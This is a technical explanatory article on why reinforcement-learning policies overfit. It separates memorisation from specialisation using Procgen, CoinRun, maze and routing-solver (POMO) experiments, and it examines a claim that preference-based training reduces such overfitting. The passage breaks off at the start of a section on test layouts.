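# Why reinforcement-learning policies overfit their training distribution, and whether learning from preferences changes it

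## Policies, rewards and the two meanings of overfitting

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more likely. Engineers use these methods to build game players, robot controllers, delivery-route planners and language models that reason through mathematics.

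The resulting programs often do well on problems like those in their training and badly on others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes programs that perform badly after slight changes to their environment, and often fail when only the random seed that sets the starting conditions is different. Researchers usually call this overfitting. The word covers two failures with different causes and remedies, and telling them apart takes a few definitions.

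### Policies and families of problems

A policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. Here it is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that usually outputs a probability for each action. The probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one complete delivery plan.

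The policy should maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If the episode length is fixed and known, $\gamma$ can be 1, and the return is then the total reward.

The states, actions, rewards and rules for moving between states together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP describes one problem, such as a single level of a game. In much of classical reinforcement learning, researchers trained and tested a policy on the same MDP, so they rarely asked how it would perform on others.

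Asking that question requires a family of problems that share a policy. The usual formalism is the contextual MDP, which adds a context $c$ that the environment draws from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and holds fixed until the end. The context can determine the starting state, how the state changes, what the policy observes and the reward. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, only the set of available actions is the same in every context. In a video game with computer-generated levels, the context is the seed used to generate the level. In route planning, it is the map of places to visit.

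Write $R(\pi, C)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$, averaged over the contexts in a set $C$. The generalisation gap is then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

Researchers use Procgen, a suite of generated games from OpenAI, to measure the generalization gap. The standard protocol trains a policy on 200 fixed levels of a game and tests it on the full distribution of levels. A policy that averaged 9 points on the 200 levels and 6 on the full distribution would have a gap of 3.

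The gap can be misleading on its own. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it is equally bad on the training and test problems. The test problems may also be easier than the training problems, which hides a weakness, or the two sets of rewards may be on different scales. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at performance on the test problems and treating the gap as a supplement.

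### How a reward changes a policy

The basic method for training a policy directly is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Let $x$ be a problem, $\tau$ a complete solution that the policy has sampled for it, and $r(x,\tau)$ the reward of that solution. The gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

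$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,\tau) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\big].$$

The first factor, the reward minus a baseline $b(x)$, is the advantage. The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the solution $\tau$ more likely. The update makes the solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the update is proportional to the size of the advantage. The method never differentiates the reward, so it works wherever a program can score a finished solution.

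Subtracting a baseline may look like tampering with the objective, but Williams proved that it leaves the gradient estimate unbiased, provided the baseline does not depend on the sampled output. The reason is short. The probabilities of all solutions sum to 1, so

$$\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

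and multiplying zero by $b(x)$ still gives zero. What the baseline does change is the variance of the estimate, which in plain REINFORCE is often high enough to slow learning, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains.

*Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) describes a good baseline as an estimate of how difficult the problem is. A route of length 8 may be excellent for a scattered set of cities and poor for a compact one, so judging it requires a comparison with what is normal for that set.

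The expectation is the part of the formula that matters for overfitting. It averages over problems from the training distribution and solutions that the current policy samples, so the policy's performance on other kinds of problems doesn't affect it.

### Routing problems and a network that solves them

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from routing, where a program can generate unlimited problems and score any answer exactly. The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every city once. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), a vehicle makes several loops from a depot and visits each customer exactly once. Each customer has a demand, and the total demand on a loop must not exceed what the vehicle can carry. Both problems are NP-hard, and no known algorithm quickly finds the best answer to every large instance. The reward is the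 negative of the total length, so a shorter route gets a higher reward.

Researchers usually train on artificial instances. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) follows the common practice of placing the cities uniformly at random in a square of side 1. For the CVRP, it gives each customer a whole-number demand from 1 to 9 and, with 100 customers, sets the vehicle's capacity to 50. The average demand is 5, so a typical instance needs at least about ten loops.

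Their solver, also named POMO (for "policy optimization with multiple optima"), uses the Attention Model, a network that Kool and colleagues had designed. The encoder turns each city's coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers, then updates the vectors in several layers, in which each city's vector takes in information from the others. The decoder builds the tour one city at a time. At each step it combines a summary of the whole map with the vectors of the first and latest cities on the tour, and computes a score $u_i$ for every city $i$. It sets the scores of cities already on the tour to minus infinity, which rules them out. A softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{u_i} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$. During training the program samples the next city from these probabilities. After training it can take the most probable city each time, which is called greedy decoding. The probability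 of a whole tour, $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ in the REINFORCE formula, is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

POMO's own contribution is in the training. A closed tour has no natural first city: a tour of five cities is the same tour from whichever of the five one begins to write it down. For the TSP, POMO therefore starts one tour from every city, 100 tours for a map of 100 cities, and takes their mean reward as the shared baseline. Suppose there were only three tours, with lengths 7.6, 7.8 and 8.3. The mean length is 7.9, the advantages are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4, and the update makes the first two tours more likely and the third less so. (Each tour's own reward enters the mean, so the baseline is not strictly independent of the tour. This does no harm. With $N$ tours it shrinks the expected update by the factor $(N-1)/N$ and leaves its direction unchanged.)

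To solve a new map, POMO again builds a tour from every starting city, this time greedily, and keeps the shortest. It can also do this on eight rotated or reflected copies of the map, which have the same best tour but may lead the network to build different ones.

The standard measure of quality is the optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution is longer than a reference solution to the same instance. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues with 100 cities, a single greedy POMO tour had an average length of 7.84 against an optimum of 7.76:

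$$\frac{7.84 - 7.76}{7.76} \approx 1.03\%.$$

(The published figure is 1.07%, presumably because it comes from unrounded lengths.) Proven optima are not available for large sets of CVRP instances, so the gap is measured against a strong conventional solver such as LKH3. This gap is negative if the new method finds shorter routes than the solver.

The two gaps are easy to confuse. The optimality gap is the difference in performance between a solver and a reference on the same problems, and the generalisation gap is the difference in a single policy's performance between two sets of problems.

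### Memorisation and specialisation

A policy trained on 200 fixed game levels can raise its score by learning general skills or by memorising facts about those levels, such as where to jump on level 17. If it memorises, it does better on the training levels than on new ones from the same distribution. This is overfitting in the strict sense used in statistics.

A policy can also do well on fresh problems from the training distribution and badly on problems from another. That is specialisation. If $C_{\text{train}}$ is the set of training problems, $p$ the distribution they came from and $q$ some other distribution, the total loss in moving from the training set to $q$ splits into two parts:

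$$R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, q) = \underbrace{R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, p)}_{\text{memorisation}} + \underbrace{R(\pi, p) - R(\pi, q)}_{\text{specialisation}}.$$

For routing solvers the first part is close to zero by construction. Kwon and colleagues generate 100,000 new random instances in each epoch, or round of training, for up to 2,000 epochs. That is up to 200 million maps, with a negligible chance that any appears twice. Kool and colleagues also generate their data on the fly, using about 1.28 million instances per epoch for 100 epochs in most of their experiments. The network has no fixed training set to memorise, so if such a solver fails on clustered cities or on a much larger map, the failure is specialisation.

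More samples from the same distribution are a natural remedy for memorisation, but they cannot be expected to cure specialisation, since a solver trained on 200 million uniform maps gains little from another million. Specialisation is also consistent with the training objective, because a policy that exploits the regularities of uniformly scattered cities is maximising that objective. Kool and colleagues even present this as an advantage. Their opening example is a conference visitor who plans a walk between posters and wants an algorithm suited to the way posters are laid out, and who does not need it to handle every possible map.

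Measuring specialisation in routing requires optimality gaps, because raw tour lengths also depend on how the cities are laid out. In the test sets of *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the reference tours average 3.66 on clustered cities and 7.79 on a grid-like layout. A solver's tours would therefore be far shorter on the clustered cities even if it performed much worse on them than on the grid.

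### Three ways in which problems can change

The distribution of problems can shift on its own, as when the cities now lie in clusters but there are still 100 of them and the aim is still a short tour. The size can also shift, as when a solver trained on 100 cities receives a map of 1,000. In *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat these as separate axes and note that most earlier work addressed only one of them, although instances in standard benchmark collections may vary in both.

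A reward shift is a change in what counts as success. For example, the map is the same, but the dispatcher who used to want the shortest route now wants the last customer served as early as possible. Contextual MDPs allow for this, since the reward may depend on the context. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the destination changes the reward, while rain or a different road surface changes what the car observes and how it moves.

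A policy can respond to a new reward only if something in its input signals the change. Some policies receive the goal $g$ as an input, and Murphy writes them as $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. POMO's input for the TSP is a list of coordinates, so given the same coordinates it will produce the same greedy tour even if the dispatcher's goal has changed.

There is little reason to expect one remedy to work for all of these shifts. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method improves generalisation in every setting, because a change that helps in some could hurt in others.

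### The claim about preferences

Pan and colleagues train routing solvers on comparisons that record which of two tours is shorter, but not by how much. In an appendix, they write that models trained purely with reinforcement learning "tend to overfit to the training data distribution" and may struggle with different reward functions in new distributions. They argue that training on preferences mitigates this overfitting because it doesn't need ground-truth reward signals.

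The overfitting they describe is specialisation, in the sense defined above. They mention different reward functions, but their test changes only the layout of the cities and customers. The reward is still the length of the route, and the comparisons are also derived from that known length. For the first half of the claim, they cite Zhou and colleagues, who attribute the poor generalisation of neural routing solvers to training on a single problem size and distribution.

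## How policies memorise their training environments

Researchers first measured overfitting in reinforcement learning as memorisation, in games and simulated control tasks. For years the main benchmark was a collection of deterministic Atari games. Agents were trained and tested on the same games, so they could score highly without learning any skill that would carry over to a new situation. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of button presses and ignores the screen. Brute once outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

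Benchmark designers responded by adding randomness. Sticky actions make the game sometimes repeat the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, and random starts begin each episode from a different position. Both defeat Brute, because a fixed sequence of button presses is useless once the game plays out differently. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether these methods would also prevent, or at least reveal, memorisation by a neural network.

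### Mazes with random rewards

The researchers built small grid mazes in which the player collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. The best possible score in every maze is 2.1, and a player who runs out of time loses 1 point. A generator builds each maze from a seed, so the researchers could train policies on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and test them on new ones from the same generator.

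In the simplest kind of maze, the best policies with a convolutional network (the usual type for images) scored 2.1 on their training mazes for all four sizes of training set. On new mazes they scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000, so the training score did not predict the test score.

To find out how much a network could memorise, Zhang and colleagues then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability $p$ in each training maze, and kept the flips the same whenever that maze came up again. At $p = 0.5$, an object's appearance carries no information about its reward, so a policy can score well only by recognising the maze and remembering which of its objects give positive rewards. The convolutional policies did this almost perfectly for 1,000 mazes, averaging a score of 2.0, and averaged 1.2 on 10,000. On new mazes they scored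 about −0.1.

Training with random starts, sticky actions or both did not prevent this. The policies did slightly better on new mazes but still fitted the random training mazes almost perfectly. Adding the randomness only at test time did not reveal the problem either, because policies that failed on new mazes still scored highly on the training mazes, even with sticky actions. Unlike Brute, a network receives the new state after a slip and can choose a suitable move from there, because it has memorised the maze and not just one route through it.

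A network that can memorise does not always do so. Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which apply the same filters everywhere in the maze, with fully connected networks, which treat each position separately. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, both scored 2.1 in training, but on new mazes the convolutional networks scored 2.0 and the fully connected ones 1.6. A larger convolutional network memorised random mazes better than the fully connected one and still generalised better on ordinary mazes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the match between network and task, since an object in an ordinary maze is worth the same wherever it lies.

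### Simulated control

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran similar tests on simulated pendulums and robot arms. In these tests, the seed sets the starting state and, in some tasks, the goal position. They trained policies on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others.

These tasks needed far fewer training problems than the mazes. In Thrower, an arm has to throw a ball into a box, and returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The return on new seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two, −53 after five and −50 after a hundred, so five seeds were nearly enough. When the task had five boxes and an input indicating the correct one, a generalisation gap remained even with 100 seeds.

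The form of the input also affected overfitting. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, a policy that received four numbers (two positions and two velocities) showed no overfitting, but one that received an image of the same scene did. In another task, the policy had to classify a photograph or handwritten digit by uncovering parts of it. Even with 10,000 training images, a gap between training and test performance persisted.

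They also ran their own version of the random-reward test. They divided the state space into three bins and multiplied the reward in some of them by a random factor between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for each seed. Policies trained on one seed learned the random reward, but those trained on 100 seeds could not memorise all the versions and mostly learned the true reward, as long as some of it remained.

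Training on more seeds helped much less with a change that was absent from all of them. When Zhang, Ballas and Pineau added noise with a variance of 0.2 to the Thrower policy's observations, the return after training on 100 seeds fell from −50 to −94, close to the −99 for a single training seed without noise. In the previous section's terms, the extra seeds had removed memorisation but not specialisation.

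### CoinRun and Procgen

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI introduced CoinRun to measure how many training levels a policy needs before it generalises in something closer to a real video game. The player starts at the far left of a level, must get past obstacles and monsters, and receives a single reward for reaching a coin at the far right. A random seed generates each level, and there are $2^{32}$ possible seeds.

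Each policy trained for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of levels, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by Nature-CNN, a three-layer network from early work on Atari, and IMPALA-CNN, a deeper network.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
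|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level and about two thirds of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network had almost closed this gap, while the smaller network still had a gap of 12 points.

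Other games needed more training levels. In a maze game where the player sees only the nearby cells, policies with a memory still had a gap of 12 points between training and new mazes after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap closed only at 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins per level, policies trained on 100 levels scored an average of 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. The training score fell to 10.4 at 1,600 levels, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, since skills learned on easy levels help with difficult ones.

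Procgen extended the test to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO policies for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The policies overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. According to OpenAI's release note, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), policies had to train on 500 to 1,000 levels in every game before they generalised to new ones at all. Larger networks again did better on unseen levels.

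### What recent work finds

Standard methods such as PPO still memorise their training levels. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO on a single level for 30 million steps. Performance on that level became stable, but rewards on unseen levels stayed low, and further training did not help. The paper proposes adjusting the reward function according to the total scores that policies trained with it earn on separate validation levels.

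In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared PPO policies with a player that presses buttons at random. The policies trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels in each of eight Procgen games. On new levels, five of the eight were clearly better than random play, sometimes by a wide margin. In Fruitbot, for example, the policy scored 22.9 and the random player scored −2.7. Two results were inconclusive, and in Heist, a maze game with locked doors, the policy was no better than random play.

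Keshari then trained the Heist policies for 25 million steps, after which they beat random play only on the 200 training levels. Their average score on those levels rose to 6.9, compared with 3.5 for random play. On new levels it was 3.0, compared with 3.2 for random play. A solved Heist level scores 10 points and an unsolved one scores zero, so the policies solved about 30% of new levels, roughly the same as random play.

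These results come from a basic method on a small budget, so they are weak evidence of the best score a specialised method could reach. The Heist result probably isn't specific to Keshari's set-up, though, because Cobbe and colleagues' own PPO curve for new levels in the easy version of Heist ended near 2.

The level counts measure memorisation but don't explain it. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one can operate in the same policy.

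### Irrelevant features that track progress

A game screen contains many details that have no bearing on the right action but happen to correlate with it in the training levels. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving to the right. They used saliency maps to identify the parts of the image that most affected the network's output, and found that these included the timer and scoreboard in the corner. In a deterministic game, the time on the clock indicates roughly how far the player has got, and so which obstacle comes next.

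Song and colleagues then trained a policy that saw only the scoreboard. It reached the same training reward of 5,000 as policies that saw the whole screen. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised average reward on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard therefore did some harm, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap between training and test reward, because policies trained without it still scored far below their training reward on unseen levels. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as the player advances.

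The general model behind this is simple. Let $s$ be the true state of the game. In level $\theta$ the policy observes

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $f$ produces the features that mean the same in every level, $g_\theta$ produces those that depend on the level, such as the background, and $h$ combines them into one image. A policy that uses only $f$ will generalise. The trouble is that $g_\theta$ also contains information about $s$, and within the training levels that information is perfectly good.

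Suppose the state is a single number $s$ and the right action is $a = s$. The policy observes two numbers, $s$ and $cs$, where $c$ is 1 in some levels and −1 in others. It computes $a = k_1 s + k_2 cs$ with learned weights $k_1$ and $k_2$. If the only training level has $c = 1$, every pair of weights with $k_1 + k_2 = 1$ gives the right action. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at $k_1 = k_2 = 0.5$. In a new level with $c = -1$, the policy's action is then $0.5s - 0.5s = 0$ for every state. If training also includes a level with $c = -1$, the weights must also satisfy $k_1 - k_2 = 1$. The only solution is then $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0$, which gives the right action in both levels.

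Song and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-step linear control problem, where gradient descent cannot remove the weight on the level-specific features, so a generalisation gap remains. In the multi-step problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. This helps to explain why policies that learn from images need so many levels. Images contain many irrelevant features, and each must fail to predict the right action somewhere in the training set before the policy stops relying on it.

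They also tested memorisation directly, by showing policies only the output of $g_\theta$. Nature-CNN memorised 30 levels of a linear control problem but not 50. IMPALA-CNN memorised two but not five, and a larger version of it could not memorise even two. Their ranking is reversed on new CoinRun levels, where the larger IMPALA network does best. The larger network has more parameters, so its resistance to memorising must come from its structure or how it trains.

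The remedies are to vary or hide the irrelevant features, or to use a network that tends to ignore them. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours during training, which improved scores on new levels. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) instead uses a policy network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the state, and reports a significant improvement on Procgen.

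This mechanism also occurs outside reinforcement learning. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. Sequential tasks add clues that track progress through the episode, such as clocks and scrolling backgrounds.

### Uncertainty about which environment it is

A finite set of training levels is consistent with many different rules for unseen levels. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that a policy should take this uncertainty into account, but that ordinary reinforcement learning does not train it to do so.

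Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours map-reading because it earns more reward. If the robot then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. The best policy in training is also the best in new zoos only if there are enough training zoos to raise the robot's accuracy on new maps above 95%.

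The formal version uses a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the policy does not see the whole state. Let $D$ be everything that the training levels reveal, and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$ the probability, given that evidence, that the true environment is $\mathcal{M}$. At the start of each episode, imagine drawing an environment from this distribution without telling the policy which one it is. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and not from chance in the game. They prove that if the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in the test equals its return in the epistemic POMDP:

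$$\mathbb{E}[J_{\text{test}}(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big].$$

So the environment is partly hidden even when every relevant fact is on the screen. The map shows where the otters are, but a robot that cannot read it reliably is in the same position as one without that information.

A guessing game shows how large the loss can be. The policy sees a picture and has up to 20 tries to name what is in it. A correct answer ends the episode with a reward of 0, and each wrong answer loses 1 point. Suppose the training data justify probabilities of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 for four possible labels of a new picture.

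In an ordinary MDP there is always an optimal policy that makes the same choice whenever it sees the same state. Such a policy names the first label, and if that is wrong, it sees the same picture and names the same label again. It loses 20 points in 36% of cases:

$$0.36 \times (-20) = -7.2.$$

A policy that remembers its wrong guesses can work down the list, and expects

$$-(0.16 \times 1 + 0.16 \times 2 + 0.04 \times 3) = -0.6.$$

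Both policies are right on the first try equally often. Both also score a perfect 0 on the training pictures, where they know every label, so the training reward does not favour the better one.

A policy without memory can still do fairly well by guessing at random. If it guesses the correct label with probability $q$, it needs $1/q$ tries on average, and it does best by guessing each label with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the label is correct. Here the square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which give guessing probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9 and an expected return of about −2.2.

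Ghosh and colleagues ran this game on a dataset of clothing pictures. Their trained policy did repeat its wrong answers. Two modified versions, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that eliminated wrong labels, matched its training performance and did better on new pictures.

Keshari's Procgen results are consistent with this. In Miner, a digging game, random play scored 1.2 on new levels. The trained policies scored 5.9 when they sampled actions from their own probabilities, but only 0.6 when they always took the most probable action. A policy that always takes the most probable action can repeat a failing move until time runs out, whereas random play would eventually get past the obstacle. Keshari also considered whether the scores were low because several buttons have the same effect in these games, which splits the probability of a good move between them, but adding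 up the probabilities of equivalent buttons did not fix the low scores. Keshari doesn't claim to have isolated the cause, and in Fruitbot, taking the most probable action worked better than sampling.

A good policy should strongly favour one action in familiar situations and spread probability over several in unfamiliar ones, so adding randomness to every policy is not a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods which encourage randomness without regard to uncertainty can do arbitrarily badly. Their remedy, LEEP, trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels. It combines them by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescaling so that the total is 1. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combination. The combined policy strongly favours one action when the four agree on it and spreads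 probability over several when they disagree.

On four Procgen games with 200 training levels, LEEP outscored PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of the untrained policy during training, and LEEP avoided the decline. Part of the improvement came from having several policies, since an ensemble without LEEP's penalty also beat PPO, though by less.

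This mechanism occurs only in sequential decisions. A classifier that gets one try does best by naming the most probable label, which is what ordinary training teaches it to do. A policy performs worse because it has to act again after a mistake, and training in a familiar environment gives it no mistakes to learn from.

### A value function that recognises levels

PPO and related methods learn a value function $V(s)$ alongside the policy. It estimates the return still to come from state $s$ and serves as the baseline in the advantage. When the input is an image, one network usually produces both the policy and the value, so they share most of their features. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sharing causes overfitting because predicting the value takes more information than choosing the action.

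They compare two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. The opening screens show the same arrangement of player, bombs and platform, and in both the right move is to go right. The backgrounds differ, one black and one blue. A PPO policy finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, and reaching the goal pays 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, chosen here for illustration, the values of the two opening screens are

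$$10 \times 0.99^{24} \approx 7.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 6.1.$$

The network can't predict the difference in value between levels from the arrangement of objects, so it has to recognise the level, for instance by learning that a black background means a high value. This lowers the training loss, and the policy can then also use the features that identify the background.

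A PPO network trained on 200 levels gave the first screen a higher value than the second, so its value function had learned something specific to the level. Separate evidence on whether this also harms the policy comes from the remedy.

Earlier experiments found that training the policy and value function in separate networks makes the policy learn much more slowly or not at all, because its own gradient is sparse and noisy and it depends on the value prediction to learn useful visual features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore moved the value function to its own network and had the policy network predict the advantage instead. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, so it depends much less on the number of steps left. For example, going right is a good move on both opening screens, however long the level is.

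IDAAC adds a second measure against level-specific features. A separate network, the discriminator, is trained to predict which of two moments in an episode came first, using the policy's features for each. The policy's feature extractor is trained to prevent the discriminator from doing this, which discourages it from encoding how much of the level remains. The full method achieved the best generalisation on Procgen at the time. This supports the argument about shared features, but because IDAAC changes several things at once, the result does not show how much of PPO's generalisation gap those features caused.

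Supervised learning has no direct counterpart to this mechanism because it doesn't use value functions, although the background colour is a familiar kind of spurious clue. Some reinforcement-learning methods also avoid the mechanism. POMO uses average tour length as its baseline instead of a value network, so its training doesn't require it to predict how long a map's tours will be.

### Data that the policy chooses for itself

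Unlike in supervised learning, the training examples in reinforcement learning depend on the policy being trained. As the policy improves, it increasingly visits the states that its most likely actions lead to. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy that explores too little can become highly specialised in a small part of the state space and perform badly elsewhere.

The narrowing can be rapid. If a level has ten forks and the policy chooses its preferred branch with probability 0.99 at each, it follows the same route in $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ of its episodes and learns almost nothing about the rest of the level. On a new level, where its choices are less reliable, it will take wrong turns and reach the kinds of places it rarely saw in training.

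Successive states within an episode also resemble each other, which further reduces the variety of the training data. *Learning to Play* (2026), on reinforcement learning in games, calls such training sets myopic and gives the example of a chess program whose training gets stuck on problems of controlling the centre. The program plays many positions but learns little about the rest of the game.

Cobbe and colleagues produced an extreme case of memorisation in Procgen. They trained policies on an endless series of levels in a fixed order and ended each episode at the first failure. A policy had to complete levels 1 to 9 to see level 10, so its skill limited how many levels it saw, and policies rarely got beyond level 20 in any game. They became competent on the first several levels, but a test with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game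 in general.

The obvious remedy is to make the policy explore more widely. In the example with ten forks, replacing one action in ten with a random choice between the branches lowers the share of episodes on the favourite route from 90% to about 54%. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy on 500 CoinRun levels and replaced some of its actions with random ones. In separate runs, they increased PPO's entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Each change improved performance on new levels more than any standard supervised-learning remedy they tried, including dropout, weight penalties and altered images.

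This looks at odds with the maze experiments, in which random starts and sticky actions helped only a little, but the interventions differ. A sticky action repeats the move the policy has just chosen, which usually leaves the player close to the intended path, while a random action can lead somewhere new. Cobbe and colleagues also expected the benefit to vary considerably between games.

The evidence for this mechanism is also harder to interpret than the evidence for the others. Random actions widen the range of states in the training data, but they also make memorised routes less reliable and favour policies that can recover from mistakes. The CoinRun experiment does not separate these effects. A cleaner test would hold the policy's randomness fixed and vary only the states it learns from. The random starts in the maze experiments come close to that, and their effect on performance in new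 mazes was small.

However, training data depends on the policy only in reinforcement learning, and unlike memorisation, this dependence remains even when the supply of problems is unlimited. A routing solver that receives new maps throughout training still learns only from the tours it samples on them. POMO forces some variety by starting a tour from every city, but the policy chooses every city after the first.

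## How routing solvers fail on unseen distributions and sizes

A routing solver such as POMO has no fixed set of maps to memorise, but it can still overfit to one kind of map. In *Improving Generalization of Neural Vehicle Routing Problem Solvers*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of POMO with the same network, one trained on uniform maps, one on clustered maps, and one on mixed maps, where only some cities lie in clusters. The table gives their average optimality gaps, in percent, on new 100-city TSP maps.

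| Training maps | Uniform test maps | Clustered test maps | Mixed test maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.17 | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| Clustered | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.34 |

Each version of the solver did best on the kind of map it was trained on. The version trained on mixed maps, which contain both scattered and clustered cities, did not do well on maps that were entirely one or the other. On uniformly scattered maps, it did worse than the version trained only on clustered maps.

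### Regularities of a uniform map

When a generator places cities uniformly at random, the number of cities in a region is roughly proportional to its area, so the spacing is similar everywhere. If there are $\rho$ cities per unit of area, the chance that a city has no neighbour within a distance $r$ is about $e^{-\pi\rho r^2}$. Away from the edges of the map, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is then

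$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\pi\rho r^2}\,dr = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\rho}},$$

which is 0.05 for 100 cities in a square of side 1. Isolated cities are extremely rare. The chance of having no neighbour within 0.2 is $e^{-4\pi}$, or about 3.5 in a million.

A solver can build patterns specific to uniform maps into its scores. For example, it can treat a distance of 0.05 as near and 0.2 as far, and assume there are cities in every direction. The training objective does not penalise this, because it averages only over uniform maps.

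When 1,000 cities are spread uniformly over the square, the average distance to the nearest neighbour falls to 0.016. Clustering can reduce the spacing locally to the same 0.016, since 100 cities in a tenth of the square are just as dense. But clustering also leaves wide gaps that the tour must cross to move between clusters. If a solver leaves a cluster before visiting all its cities, it must return later, which adds two long moves.

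### The standard test layouts

Researchers test for specialisation with a handful of artificial layouts. Apart from the clustered and mixed maps, the usual recipes start with a uniform map and move some of its cities:

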